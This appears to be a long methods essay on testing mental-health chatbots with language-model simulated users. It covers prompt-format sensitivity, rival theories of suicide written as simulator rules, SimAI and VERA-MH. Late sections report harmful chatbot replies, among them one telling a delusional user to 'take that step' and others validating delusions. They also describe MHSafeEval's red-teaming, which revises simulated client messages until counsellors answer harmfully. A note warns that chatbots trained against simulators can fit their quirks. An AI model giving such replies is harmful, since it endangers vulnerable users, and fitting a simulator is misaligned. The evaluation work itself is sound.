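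Three inputs, not counting their interactions, explained about half of the variance in predicted deaths in one scenario and two thirds in the other: the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the delay before isolating cases, and the effect of social distancing on contact between people. The last two describe how people and governments respond, rather than the disease itself.

The analysis also showed how misleading a single run can be. Under the stricter policy, the average predicted number of deaths was almost twice what the model gives with its standard values, and the relative uncertainty in the predictions was about three times that in the inputs.

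### What language models add

The chatbot formula gives the same answer every time for the same *w* and *k*, but a language model playing a patient doesn't. An evaluator who runs each setting only once may mistake random variation for the effect of an input. *Advances in Surrogate Modeling for Biological Agent-Based Simulations* (2025) describes a variance-based method that wrongly attributed random variation to the inputs.

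The remedy is to repeat each setting and treat chance as one more source of variance. Suppose chance adds as much variance to a single comparison of A and B as *w* and *k* do together. With one run per setting, chance then accounts for half of the total variance, and the share due to the weight alone falls from 75 to 37.5 per cent. Averaging ten runs per setting reduces the share due to chance to about 9 per cent.

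Evaluators can also lower the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its words. Li and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3 in their test of simulated attitudes to online security. They point out that repeated runs barely vary at this setting, so they could have made almost any difference statistically significant by adding runs. Statistical significance at a low temperature therefore doesn't show that a change is important, and evaluators should judge the change by its size.

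Thorough checks require many language model calls because runs must be repeated. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) used more than four million calls to vary only the temperature and a few related settings across nine experiments.

The language model that plays the users is also an input. When *Lost in Simulation* (2026) switched this model from one version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to another, the same agent's success rate changed by nearly 9 percentage points.

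### The same character in a different format

Designers tend to assume that a prompt's wording doesn't matter as long as its content stays the same. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, tested this assumption with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Two copies of the same language model played ten rounds, and the researchers ran each condition thirty times.

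Ye and colleagues gave every player the same character, a strategist who wants the highest long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit, but wrote the description as a short paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. With GPT-5.2, players given the list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than players given the paragraph. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and about 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

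Ye, Cao and colleagues published a fuller analysis in October in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026). GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2 per cent of rounds with the paragraph and 23.0 per cent with the list. DeepSeek's largest gap between formats was 7.7 points, still small but no longer negligible.

Format may not be the whole explanation. The paragraph version describes the player as "a strategic participant" at the start and mentions staying competitive only in passing at the end, whereas the list version makes "Stay strategic and competitive" a separate instruction. The program also counts unreadable answers as defections, so a format that produced more of them would appear to reduce cooperation. The logs record which answers were unreadable, so this is easy to check. Whatever the cause, designers face the same practical problem, because few would expect such changes to matter.

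The October analysis also compared games against another copy of the model with games against four simple programmed opponents, such as one that always defects. For GPT-5.2, switching from the paragraph to the list changed cooperation by an average of 27 points against the programmed opponents and by 75 against a copy of itself. When two language models react to each other, the effect of a small change in wording can grow over the rounds, or shrink, as it did with DeepSeek. A simulated patient and a chatbot also react to each other, usually for many more than ten turns.

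Some rewordings do not visibly change the results. In *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents*, Williams and Hosseinichimeh (2026) simulated an epidemic in a town where ChatGPT decided each day whether each of 100 residents would stay at home. Writing that a resident "is aware of" the virus instead of "knows about" it made no significant difference, though they ran each version only five times, which is too few to rule out a modest effect. Changing the phrase to "learns about" made residents more cautious, but that may be the right response, because someone who has just learned of a virus is in a different situation from someone who already knew.

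### When sensitivity is a fault

Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network, where the effects of their changes are harder to classify as faults. A hundred agents with fixed opinions on regulating AI posted, reposted and replied for fifteen rounds, and saw posts only from their direct neighbours. The researchers measured the share of interactions between agents on the same side, and counted a share above half as an echo chamber.

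In the May results for GPT-5.2, the share rose from 46 to 54 per cent when the network linked slightly more like-minded agents at the start. Putting supporters or opponents of regulation in the best-connected positions changed the strength of the echo chamber, but the share stayed between 69 and 76 per cent. Showing agents ten posts instead of five raised the share from 54 to 57 per cent. Changing how often agents became active, or how many rounds they remembered, had no significant effect.

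Ye and colleagues got partly different results in October. How often GPT-5.2's agents became active now had a significant effect, and the number of posts they saw did not. The researchers also changed their statistical tests between the two papers, which may explain some of the difference. It is risky to leave an input out of later checks because it once seemed harmless.

Who is connected to whom plausibly affects echo chambers in real life, so a result that depends on it may hold for some networks but not others. Ye and colleagues call such inputs *context-relevant*. In the chatbot example, *w* is context-relevant, so if the ranking of A and B depends on *w*, the evaluator can report which chatbot is safer for which weights. Whether a simulated person is described in a paragraph or a bulleted list doesn't correspond to any real-world condition, so a result that depends on the format is a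 product of the implementation.

Ye and colleagues sort design choices into three levels to help researchers decide what to vary. The last column below applies these levels to the simulated trial of alcohol counsellors.

| Level | What to vary | Examples in the alcohol trial |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Language model, character, beliefs, memory | The model playing the patient, the patient's starting hopelessness |
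| Interaction | Who acts when, available actions, timing of interventions | The limit on messages, whether a patient can end a session early |
| System | Environment, rules, size and mix of the population | The mix of types of drinker, the rule that ends treatment after a dropout |

An evaluator can vary many aspects of presentation, including the format of a description, the order of the instructions, the choice of synonyms, and whether the model receives earlier events as a transcript or a summary. Nobody can test everything, so Ye and colleagues suggest starting with the inputs closest to the mechanism behind the claim. They also recommend trying several alternatives for each input, and testing several language models before making a general claim about language models. They expect evaluators to test more when the claim is stronger.

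### A plan for a small budget

If the outcome rule is an equation and the program has saved the hopelessness and isolation scores, an evaluator can recalculate the risk for thousands of values of *w* without running another conversation. Changing *k* requires running the conversations again, because a more isolated user may write different messages. When a language model selects the outcomes from a list, as in the alcohol trial, there is no *w* to change, and varying the outcome rule requires new calls to the model.

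Suppose an evaluator wants to compare two chatbots, has fifteen characters, and can run about a thousand simulated users. Running each character once with each chatbot uses only thirty of them.

| Step | Settings | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculate the risk with different weights | Thousands | 0 |
| Repeat the original set-up unchanged | 5 | 150 |
| Reword the prompts without changing their meaning | 5 | 150 |
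| Change the language model that plays the user | 2 | 60 |
| Vary all the remaining inputs at once, at random | 20 | 600 |
| Total | | 960 |

The unchanged repeats show how much the result varies by chance, and the rewordings matter only if they change the result by more than that. *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026), which compares human and AI moderators of online discussions, used the same design on a fifth of its data. The researchers had a language model write the five alternative prompts so that their preferences would not influence the wording, and then checked the prompts.

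The twenty random settings are the most useful part of the plan. If A is safer in all twenty, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that it would be safer in at least 86 per cent of the space. The calculation is the same for three inputs or thirty, because it estimates only how often the conclusion holds, not how much each input contributes to it. In the example with *w* and *k*, A would be safer in about eleven of the twenty settings, and the evaluator would know not to publish a ranking.

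Each setting has only fifteen users per chatbot, so the comparison should use average risk scores. Differences in the number of suicides or other rare events would be mostly chance. Dou and colleagues paid ten cents per conversation for their simulated students and writers. At that price, 960 users with four sessions each would cost about 400 dollars, though long therapy sessions would cost more. A full Sobol analysis of ten inputs would need 12,000 settings and therefore 360,000 simulated users.

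### A rule that no weight can produce

Analysts varied CovidSim's inputs across wide ranges, and the predictions still did not cover the actual number of deaths in either scenario. Some of the error came from the scenarios' assumptions about how fast the virus spread and when restrictions began. Some may have come from processes missing from the model, which changing the inputs cannot add.

The chatbot example has the same limit. Suppose harm really occurs only when hopelessness and isolation are both at 4 or more. Making a user more isolated is then harmless if their hopelessness is 2 and dangerous if it is 5. In the weighted sum, an extra point of isolation adds 1 − *w* to the risk however hopeless the user is. Changing *k* alters the scores that go into the sum but not how the sum combines them.

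Adding a threshold to the weighted sum doesn't help. A user with 4 for both scores has a risk of 4 whatever the weight, so the threshold can't be higher than 4. But a user with a hopelessness of 5 and an isolation of 3 also reaches 4 if *w* is at least 0.5, and a user with a hopelessness of 3 and an isolation of 5 does if *w* is 0.5 or less. So whatever the weight, the weighted sum with a threshold classifies at least one user as harmed who isn't harmed under the true rule.

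An evaluator could also vary the rule as an input, though rules don't lie along a range as weights do, and only some rules have a threshold. *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision Rules in an Agent-Based Agro-Ecological Model* (2026) calls the usual variance-based methods inadequate for models with optional parts like this. Sampling more values of *w* and *k* won't test the rule that harm needs both conditions unless someone writes that rule into the simulator.

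## Running the same systems under rival theories

An evaluator who suspects the outcome rule is wrong can write a different one into the simulator and run the same chatbots again. Varying the numbers in the original rule isn't enough, because a theory with the wrong variables or links may stay wrong whatever numbers go into it.

The evaluator first chooses theories that experts defend, since anyone can invent a theory that supports or contradicts a given result. They write each theory as update and outcome rules before seeing how any chatbot does under it. The chatbots, characters and language models stay the same throughout. The evaluator then compares the chatbots in pairs and reports which comparisons have the same result under every theory.

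As with different weights, the evaluator can apply rival outcome rules to one set of saved scores if the simulator tracked every variable those rules use. To compare rival update rules, the evaluator has to run new conversations.

### Four theories of suicide as rules

The simplest theory is that hopelessness alone drives suicide. A simulator for it needs one variable, which changes only through conversation.

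A simulator based on Joiner's interpersonal theory needs four variables: burdensomeness, isolation, hopelessness and capability for suicide. According to *Why do adolescents attempt suicide?*, a systematic review, the hopelessness is specifically about feeling like a burden and feeling cut off. *First- and Second-Generation Psychological Theories of Suicidal Behaviour* explains that self-injury and earlier attempts can increase capability, so the simulator also needs a rule that raises it after each one. Under this theory, if a chatbot fails to prevent self-injury in the first week, an attempt in the third week becomes more likely. The theory is worth testing as a rival but is not established, since Forkmann and colleagues found that its full combination of factors did not predict attempts.

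Rory O'Connor proposed the *integrated motivational-volitional model* in 2011 and refined it in 2018, according to *The IMV Model of Suicide*, a page by his research group. In the motivational part, defeat or humiliation makes a person feel trapped, which leads to suicidal thoughts. The volitional part explains why only some people act on these thoughts, through factors such as access to means, impulsiveness and knowing someone who died by suicide. David Klonsky and Alexis May's *three-step theory*, from 2015, also separates suicidal thoughts from acts, but in this theory the thoughts begin with pain and hopelessness instead of defeat.

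In a *network* theory, symptoms cause each other. Insomnia might make a person ruminate, and rumination might take away their pleasure in things, without any underlying disease. *A network perspective on suicidal behavior* contrasts this with a tumour that makes someone cough up blood, where a single underlying cause produces the symptom.

Each theory could be written as many sets of rules. The table gives one simple set for each theory, with scores from 1 to 5 and invented cut-offs.

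| Theory | Update rule, besides the effects of conversation | Outcome rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness alone | None | Risk rises with hopelessness |
| Interpersonal theory | Each self-injury adds 1 to capability | Burdensomeness or isolation at 4 or more: wish to be dead. Both, with hopelessness at 4 or more: active wish to die. With capability at 4 or more as well: attempt possible |
| Motivational-volitional model | Defeat at 4 or more adds 1 to entrapment each week, unless the person copes well | Entrapment at 4 or more: suicidal thoughts. With access to means as well: attempt possible |
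| Network | Each week, every symptom moves halfway towards the symptom that feeds it | Risk rises with hopelessness |

The network here is a loop in which isolation feeds insomnia, insomnia feeds rumination, rumination feeds hopelessness, and hopelessness feeds isolation.

### Three chatbots under four theories

We can now apply all four theories to chatbots A and B from the earlier example, and to chatbot D, which leaves the user as hopeless and isolated as the scale allows. A makes the user hopeful but isolated, and keeps them up at night chatting. It also asks about the pills they have been saving and persuades them to take these back to a pharmacy. B leaves the user hopeless but gets them to phone a brother, who is glad to hear from them. Neither B nor D asks about the pills.

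| After two sessions | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Isolation | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Burdensomeness | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Capability | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Entrapment | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Insomnia | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Rumination | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Pills at home | No | Yes | Yes |

For the network, the evaluator also has to simulate the following weeks. With chatbot A, hopelessness starts at 2 and rumination at 4, so a week later hopelessness is halfway between them, at 3. Over the next three weeks it climbs to 3.75, 4.25 and about 4.4, because the sleepless, isolated user keeps ruminating. With chatbot B, hopelessness stays at 4 for the first week, then falls to 3.75, 3.25 and about 2.9 over the next three. A looks better after one week, the two are level after two weeks, and B looks better from the third week on.

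| Theory | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness alone | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Interpersonal theory | Wish to be dead | No suicidal thoughts | Attempt possible |
| Motivational-volitional model | Suicidal thoughts | Attempt possible | Attempt possible |
| Network, hopelessness after four weeks | 4.4 | 2.9 | 5 |

A is safer than D under all four theories, and the evaluator can report that. B is safer than D under three theories and as safe as D under the fourth. A and B are each safer than the other under two theories, so their order depends on the theory.

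Such a disagreement is useful as a guide to what to study next. The first and last rows differ on whether an isolated person's new hope lasts a month, which researchers could find out by asking people. Settling the disagreement by a vote would be a mistake, because leaving out the network would have made A win by two to one without any change in the chatbots.

### Equations for suicidal thoughts

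The invented cut-offs fill a gap in the theories themselves. Wang, Robinaugh and colleagues point out in *Mathematical and Computational Modeling of Suicide as a Complex Dynamical System* that psychologists have stated their theories of suicide in words, which leave out the strength, form and timing of each effect. Such a theory doesn't specify how much distress it takes to make someone suicidal, or whether the thoughts should follow the same day or the next week. A designer has to supply these details, so two designers may build quite different simulators from the same theory.

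Wang and colleagues wrote their own theory as equations instead. In their *General Escape Theory*, stress causes distress, distress causes an urge to escape, and thinking about suicide is one way of escaping. Hopelessness is not a separate variable but one of several kinds of distress. Cui, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing multidimensional formal dynamic models in psychology*, give the core of the model with its standard values:

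change in distress = 1.5 × distress × (0.1 − distress) + 1.5 × stress − 0.1 × suicidal thoughts

change in urge = 2.5 × distress − 3 × urge

change in suicidal thoughts = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−90 × (urge − 0.5))) − 1.5 × suicidal thoughts

The fraction in the last equation works almost like a switch, staying close to 0 when the urge is below 0.5 and close to 1 when it is above. If distress holds steady at 0.54, the urge settles at 0.45 and suicidal thoughts at about 0.007. If distress holds steady at 0.66, the urge settles at 0.55 and suicidal thoughts at 0.66, roughly ninety times as high. People surveyed several times a day in studies likewise report that suicidal thoughts are absent most of the time and then come on quickly.

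The switch matters for comparing chatbots. Suppose one chatbot lowers a user's distress from 0.66 to 0.54 and another lowers a different user's from 0.54 to 0.42. A rule that adds up distress gives them equal credit. In this model, the first chatbot nearly eliminates its user's suicidal thoughts, while the second has no visible effect on them because its user had hardly any to begin with.

The full model has seven equations, including one for other ways of escaping, such as drinking and self-injury. When Wang and colleagues made these behaviors effective at reducing distress, suicidal thoughts did not appear even under high stress. Weakening only that effect made them appear.

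Steenstra and colleagues count every relapse into drinking as a harm. Under the escape theory, a relapse could also bring relief and keep suicidal thoughts away for a while, though it would not change the source of the stress. A chatbot that persuaded someone to stop drinking without giving them another way to cope could therefore look good in the alcohol trial and dangerous under the escape theory. This example is not advice to drink, but it shows that the same event can be good under one theory and bad under another.

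The motivational-volitional model also exists as a program. *Simulation of a 'suicidal mind'*, by Maayan, Page and colleagues, simulates how defeat, entrapment, suicidal thoughts and suicidal behaviour change over time in one person. Its supplement describes an input for coping, which affects how the person responds to events and how strongly defeat leads to entrapment. Experts examined 4.2 million runs and found the behaviour consistent with their expectations. This is a good check for programming mistakes but a weak test of the theory, especially as O'Connor is one of the six authors. The program uses abstract units because there is so little data on how these states change over time, and it can't yet supply a probability of suicide.

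*A Computational Model of Hopelessness and Active-Escape Bias in Suicidality* (Karvelis and Diaconescu, 2022) is another starting point. It combines hopelessness with a tendency to act to escape something unpleasant.

Writing a theory as equations makes its assumptions visible, but they can still be wrong. Cui and colleagues replaced the squared term in the equation for distress with a simpler linear one, and the model's behaviour hardly changed. They also examined a model of panic attacks. Its designers had tried several forms of two equations and concluded that only one combination produced attacks, but Cui and colleagues found another. They conclude that a match with observed patterns gives little support to the exact equations, so simulated experiments on treatments may be less reliable. Evaluating chatbots with simulated users is much the same kind of experiment.

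### SimAI: a network for each user

The equations above have no term for a chatbot's messages. SimAI, which Li and colleagues released in November 2026, combines a network theory with conversation. Each simulated user has a causal graph whose nodes are stimuli, thoughts, emotions, behaviours and bodily sensations. The arrows have no strengths, so the graph specifies little beyond which nodes affect which.

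SimAI uses two language models, both versions of the small open model Qwen3-8B. The *Observer* reads a patient's profile and draws the graph. The *Actor* receives the graph and plays the patient. Between 1 and 16 per cent of the arrows are marked as things the patient doesn't recognise or mention at first.

After training the Observer on GPT-5's graphs of the 516 therapy cases, Li and colleagues rewarded it for drawing better ones:

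reward = 0.1 × format + 0.6 × plausibility + 0.3 × coverage − penalty for size

GPT-5-mini scored plausibility by judging whether the patient's complaints supported each arrow. Coverage is the share of points with at least one well-supported arrow, and the penalty applies to graphs with more than ten arrows.

To train the Actor, Li and colleagues had it hold five conversations based on each graph, and the Observer tried to redraw the graph from each conversation. If the graph has five arrows and the Observer draws four, three of them correct, 75 per cent of its arrows are right and it has found 60 per cent of the originals. The conversation's score combines these two figures, in this case into 0.67. Li and colleagues paired the highest-scoring conversation with the lowest-scoring one, and used about 6,900 such pairs to train the Actor to produce conversations more like the higher-scoring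 ones.

This is an ingenious way to make a language model follow a theory, but the score measures only whether the theory comes through in the conversation. If a graph had the arrow between anxiety and poor concentration the wrong way round, the Actor would be rewarded for conveying the mistake. GPT-5-mini is also not an independent judge of graphs modelled on GPT-5's. Li and colleagues acknowledge that consistency with the graphs doesn't show that the graphs capture the causes of human behaviour.

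The Actor's prompt contains further assumptions that apply to every user, whatever the graph. Each message must move from an event to an interpretation, then to a feeling or bodily change, and then to a behaviour. This sequence is itself a theory, and it fits poorly with graphs in which a behaviour causes an emotion. The prompt also requires suicidal thoughts to stay passive and vague, with no intent or plan. This is a sensible precaution, but researchers would have to change the prompt to test a theory about who moves from thoughts to acts.

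Li and colleagues used 42 simulated users to test three chatbots from 2025 or earlier in long conversations about delusional beliefs, with part of the conversation already filled in. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average risk score and the highest safety score, GPT-4o was the riskiest, and Gemini 3 Pro came in between. In one exchange, a user had come to see their body as something to leave behind, and the chatbot told them to "take that step".

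These findings are about behaviour, and that reply is dangerous under any theory of psychosis. The ranking could still depend on the graphs, because they influence what the users say. An evaluator could run the same 42 users without graphs and compare the risk scores, which would show whether the network theory makes any difference to the safety results. Li and colleagues made a similar comparison for realism. Adding GPT-5's graphs to an untrained Qwen model raised its realism from 3.6 to 3.9 out of 5, as judged by GPT-5, and left the variety of its behaviour unchanged.

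### What agreement between theories is worth

In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), the biologist Richard Levins defended using several flawed models to study the same problem. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", by which he meant that every model simplifies, but if models with different simplifications lead to the same result, the result probably doesn't come from any one simplification.

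Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that this works only if one of the models is true. If all of them are false, or nobody knows whether any is true, their agreement may reflect an assumption they share. Levins replied that the method separates conclusions that depend on the models' common core from those that depend on the parts that vary. That is a fair defence, but the common core then needs evidence other than the models' agreement.

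The objection is serious. Chatbot C persuades a heavy drinker to stop overnight, yet it could do well under all four theories of suicide because none of them has a variable for alcohol withdrawal. Likewise, the finding that A is safer than D holds if at least one of the four theories is right about those two chatbots, but it may be false if all four are wrong.

In *As Others See Us* (1987), the statistician David Freedman criticised *path models*, which are diagrams of causes with a number on each arrow. Researchers estimate the numbers from correlations, but reading them causally depends on assumptions about the arrows that the correlations can't confirm. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 between isolation and hopelessness, 0.5 between hopelessness and suicidal thoughts, and 0.3 between isolation and suicidal thoughts. Three diagrams fit these figures perfectly, because each implies that the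 third correlation is the product of the first two (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3).

| Diagram | Would reducing isolation reduce suicidal thoughts? |
|---|---|
| Isolation → hopelessness → suicidal thoughts | Yes |
| Isolation ← hopelessness → suicidal thoughts | No |
| Isolation ← hopelessness ← suicidal thoughts | No |

An evaluator can treat the three diagrams as rivals and run the same chatbots under each. A chatbot that gets people to phone their families helps against suicidal thoughts under the first diagram but not under the other two. The table of harms in the alcohol trial is in effect a path diagram without numbers, and even a close match with human correlations would not show which way its arrows should point.

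The economist Robert Lucas raised a different problem in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Relationships in past data reflect how people behaved under past policies, and people may behave differently when the policy changes. Theories drawn from human therapy may fail in the same way when the therapist is a chatbot. Suppose a counsellor's encouragement makes patients feel less of a burden because a busy person has chosen to spend an hour with them. A chatbot that answers anyone at any hour gives them no such evidence, so the same words may help less. Comparing rival theories won't reveal this error if they all rest on experience with human therapists. Lucas's criticism also applies if developers train a chatbot to score well in a simulator. Li and colleagues warn that such training could fit the chatbot to quirks of the simulator instead of people's needs.

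Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed including a model's error in the calculation. Their *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001) treats an observation as

observation = scale × simulator's output + model error + measurement error.

The model error remains even when every parameter has its best value. For two chatbots, and with the scale at 1, this gives

true difference = simulated difference + (error for B − error for A).

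If the simulated risk is 5 per cent for chatbot A and 8 per cent for chatbot B, the simulated difference is 3 percentage points. If the simulator's errors for the two chatbots could differ by up to 4 points in either direction, the true difference could be anywhere from −1 to 7 points, and the evaluator can't rank the chatbots.

Kennedy and O'Hagan estimated a simulator's error by comparing its output with observations of the real system. Nobody has such observations for suicides among the users of particular chatbots, so an evaluator would have to guess. The spread of results across rival theories gives some idea of how large the error could be, but it is probably an underestimate, because a mistake common to all the theories doesn't add to the spread.

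### One language model behind every theory

Simulations run under rival theories can share a language model as well as psychological assumptions. If a single model plays every patient and selects every outcome, it may produce much the same story whichever theory the prompt describes. Results under four theories would then agree because the same model produced them all.

One remedy is to have the language model write the patient's messages while ordinary code updates the scores and applies the outcome rule. Taillandier and colleagues argue that research into causes requires this kind of arrangement, in which the language model has a limited role inside a program that people can inspect. They also want evidence that the combined system explains more than a simple model without a language model. Code doesn't remove the problem completely, because the program still needs a way to translate a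 chatbot's message into a change in hopelessness, and it usually uses a language model for this.

Another remedy is to run every theory on language models from several companies. Four theories and three language models produce twelve rankings to compare. If the rankings vary more between the language models than between the theories, the choice of language model matters more than the choice of psychological theory.

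### Deleting and reversing a link

An evaluator can also test directly whether a language model follows the theory in its prompt. For the link from hopelessness to suicidal thoughts, the evaluator writes three versions of the prompt. One states the link, another leaves it out, and the third reverses it, so that patients have more suicidal thoughts when they are hopeful. With each version, the model generates many weeks for a patient with low hopelessness and many for the same patient with high hopelessness. The table shows three invented results, two extreme and one more likely. Each figure is the rate of suicidal thoughts at high hopelessness minus the rate at low hopelessness, in percentage points.

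| Version of the prompt | Model follows the prompt | Model ignores the prompt | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link stated | +30 | +30 | +30 |
| Link deleted | 0 | +30 | +20 |
| Link reversed | −30 | +30 | −5 |

These models are indistinguishable under the original prompt alone. In the mixture, about 20 of the 30 points come from the model's existing assumptions about hopeless people. The test takes little compute because it can reuse the end of a saved session. Running 200 weeks for each combination of patient and version, or 1,200 in total, gives a margin of error of about 7 points on a 30-point difference.

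Reversal can also mean swapping cause and effect, so that suicidal thoughts cause hopelessness. Testing that requires a different experiment, in which the evaluator sets the level of suicidal thoughts and measures whether hopelessness changes afterwards.

The word "hopelessness" may be enough to restore a deleted causal link, because the model was trained on so much text about hopeless people. The evaluator can repeat the test with a neutral label, such as "variable Q", to see how much of the effect depends on the name. They should also check the character description and the list of events for other hints of the link.

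An evaluator could separate the effects of the scores and the transcript in the alcohol trial by pairing the transcript of a kind session with the scores of a desperate patient, and the transcript of a cruel session with the scores of a calm one. If the outcomes vary with the transcript but not with the scores, the ten state variables have little effect on which simulated patients die.

SimAI is well suited to deletion tests because the arrows in its prompt are numbered and the Actor must not reverse, skip or invent any. To delete an arrow, the evaluator has to remove its line from the prompt. Marking it as hidden isn't enough, because the arrow stays in the prompt and the conversation can activate it. If the Observer still draws the missing arrow, either the Actor conveyed it anyway or the Observer assumed it. To tell which happened, human readers could mark the arrows they find in the transcripts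 without knowing which one was removed.

A deletion test can also show whether a ranking of chatbots depends on a particular link. Suppose A still comes out safer than B after the evaluator deletes the link from hopelessness to suicidal thoughts. The model may be supplying the link itself, or A's advantage may come from something else, such as getting the pills out of the house. If results from single weeks show that varying hopelessness no longer affects suicidal thoughts, the model isn't supplying the link, and the evaluator can look for another reason why A does better.

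## Deciding what the results can support

An evaluator can report some findings without running every test described so far. Showing that a chatbot once agreed with a patient's delusion takes far less evidence than showing that it doubles the risk of suicide. The table ranks five claims by how much they depend on the simulator's causal theory, starting with the least dependent.

| Claim | What has to be right | Tests needed |
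|---|---|---|
| The AI said this | A person could plausibly send the messages that led to it | Read the transcript, record the AI's version and settings, send the same messages again |
| It says this often with such users | The mix of simulated users and the way they write | Compare the users with people, run many characters repeatedly, check the scorer against clinicians, reword the prompts |
| A is safer than B | For behaviour, both systems meet comparable users. For outcomes, the causal theory also ranks the two correctly | The tests above, a duplicate entry, a check for user drift and another language model as the user. For outcomes, also varied parameters and rival theories |
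| It raises risk by this much | The whole causal theory, including its numbers | The tests above, causal evidence for every link, realistic background rates and a match with an effect measured in people |
| It is safe | All of this, and the simulator leaves out no serious harm | No simulation is enough. Trials with people and monitoring after release |

An evaluator who calls A safer than B should say whether the claim is about behaviour or outcomes.

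To support a claim about the size of a risk, a simulator has to reproduce how much a chatbot changes an outcome, as well as the outcome's overall level. It might correctly reproduce how lonely chatbot users are and still be wrong about how much a chatbot changes their loneliness. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) does the right kind of test by comparing an intervention's simulated effect with its effect in a human field experiment.

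### Exploration, mechanism and intervention

Ye and colleagues sort claims by their purpose. An *exploratory* claim suggests a possibility worth studying, and the researcher only has to check that it doesn't depend on a single prompt, run or language model. A *mechanism* claim explains why something happens, so it needs broader checks that also cover the characters, their memory and the rules of interaction. An *intervention* claim is about what a product or policy would do. It needs the strictest checks, because readers may mistake simulated effects for reliable predictions.

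In the alcohol trial, the claim that a therapy prompt makes GPT-5 less cautious is a good exploratory claim. The claim that co-rumination drives patients into breakdowns is a mechanism claim. Advising clinics against a counsellor because its simulated patients died by suicide would involve an intervention claim.

Evaluators can make a claim about mechanisms without noticing. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) points out that anyone who simulates conditions nobody has observed is implicitly claiming to know which parts of the system cause the result. An evaluator who predicts fewer suicides if B's users switched to A is making such a claim.

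Ye and colleagues also propose an "audit card" for each claim. The researcher states the claim, lists the changes to test, decides in advance what result would preserve the claim, reports how sensitive it was, and defines its scope. There are four possible verdicts, which the invented chatbots can illustrate:

| Verdict | Example |
|---|---|
| Robust | A is safer than D under all four theories of suicide |
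| Scope-limited | A is safer than B only for some weights of hopelessness and isolation |
| Implementation-sensitive | The ranking reverses when a character description becomes a bulleted list |
| Inconclusive | There are too few runs to tell |

Ye and colleagues treat robustness only as a sign that a finding is stable enough to be worth comparing with reality. They accept that it is weaker than evidence from people.

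### What one dangerous reply shows

Steenstra and colleagues defend their method by arguing that if a chatbot validates a simulated patient's delusion, it could also validate a real person's. They call this capacity for harm "independent of the interlocutor" and consider it evidence for keeping the chatbot away from patients.

This is a good argument about what a chatbot can do, and it needs no theory of suicide or psychosis.

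But "independent of the interlocutor" is too strong, because the user's words help determine whether a chatbot's capacity for harm appears. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on conversations in which a chatbot's reply had scored at least 7 out of 10 for concerning behaviour. The researchers replaced the user's previous message with a calmer one and had the same chatbot reply again. Its answers were much less concerning than its answers to the original message.

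An evaluator should check that people could plausibly send the messages that led to the dangerous reply. Professionals who read the alcohol trial's transcripts complained about endless arguments over metaphors. The evaluator could shorten the simulated patient's messages, remove most of the metaphors and rerun the test. If the chatbot still endorses the delusion, ordinary users are more likely to encounter the fault. If the fault appears only after forty messages of elaborate metaphor, it is real but probably rarer.

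### Why the argument does not extend to rates

Some evaluators search for failures, so the failure rates they report don't apply to ordinary use. In *MHSafeEval*, Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) had a language model revise a simulated client's messages until the counsellor's replies became harmful. This succeeded in 91 to nearly 100 per cent of cases, depending on the counsellor.

A failure rate depends on the mix of users even without such a search. In this invented example, chatbot X fails mainly with users at high risk of suicide, while chatbot Y fails equally often with all users.

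| Users' risk of suicide | X's failures | Y's failures | Share of users in the test | Share of users in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30% | 12% | One third | 5% |
| Medium | 10% | 12% | One third | 15% |
| Low | 5% | 12% | One third | 80% |
| Overall in the test | 15% | 12% | | |
| Overall in reality | 7% | 12% | | |

Y has fewer failures than X in the test but would have more in reality. Y might still be the better choice if failures with high-risk users matter most. Reporting each group's results separately lets readers see this without the evaluator having to guess the true mix of users.

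A single dangerous reply shows that a chatbot can fail, but a test that finds none doesn't rule out failure. Suppose a chatbot makes no dangerous mistake in 180 conversations with simulated users at risk of suicide. If the conversations are independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. OpenAI has reported that roughly 1.2 million people a week indicate a suicidal plan or intent to ChatGPT. If each of them had one such conversation, a failure rate of 1.7 per cent would mean about 20,000 failures a week. The 1.7 per cent limit applies to real users only if they resemble the simulated ones.

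### Scoring replies instead of outcomes

Evaluators can avoid many causal assumptions by scoring only what the chatbot writes, not what happens to the user afterwards. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) does this for suicide risk. Language models play 100 characters, 90 with some risk of suicide and ten with none. The recommended test has two conversations per character. Another language model then answers up to 35 questions about each conversation, most of them yes-or-no, such as whether the chatbot neglected to do something important.

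The questions cover five areas: whether the chatbot detects a possible risk, asks about it, guides the user to human help, is supportive, and respects the limits of an AI. The worst fault in each area determines the rating, from "best practice" to "high potential for harm".

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested this scoring on 90 simulated conversations, using an earlier version with ten characters. Three clinicians rated each conversation. They agreed with each other at 0.77, and a GPT-4o scorer agreed with their consensus at 0.81, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

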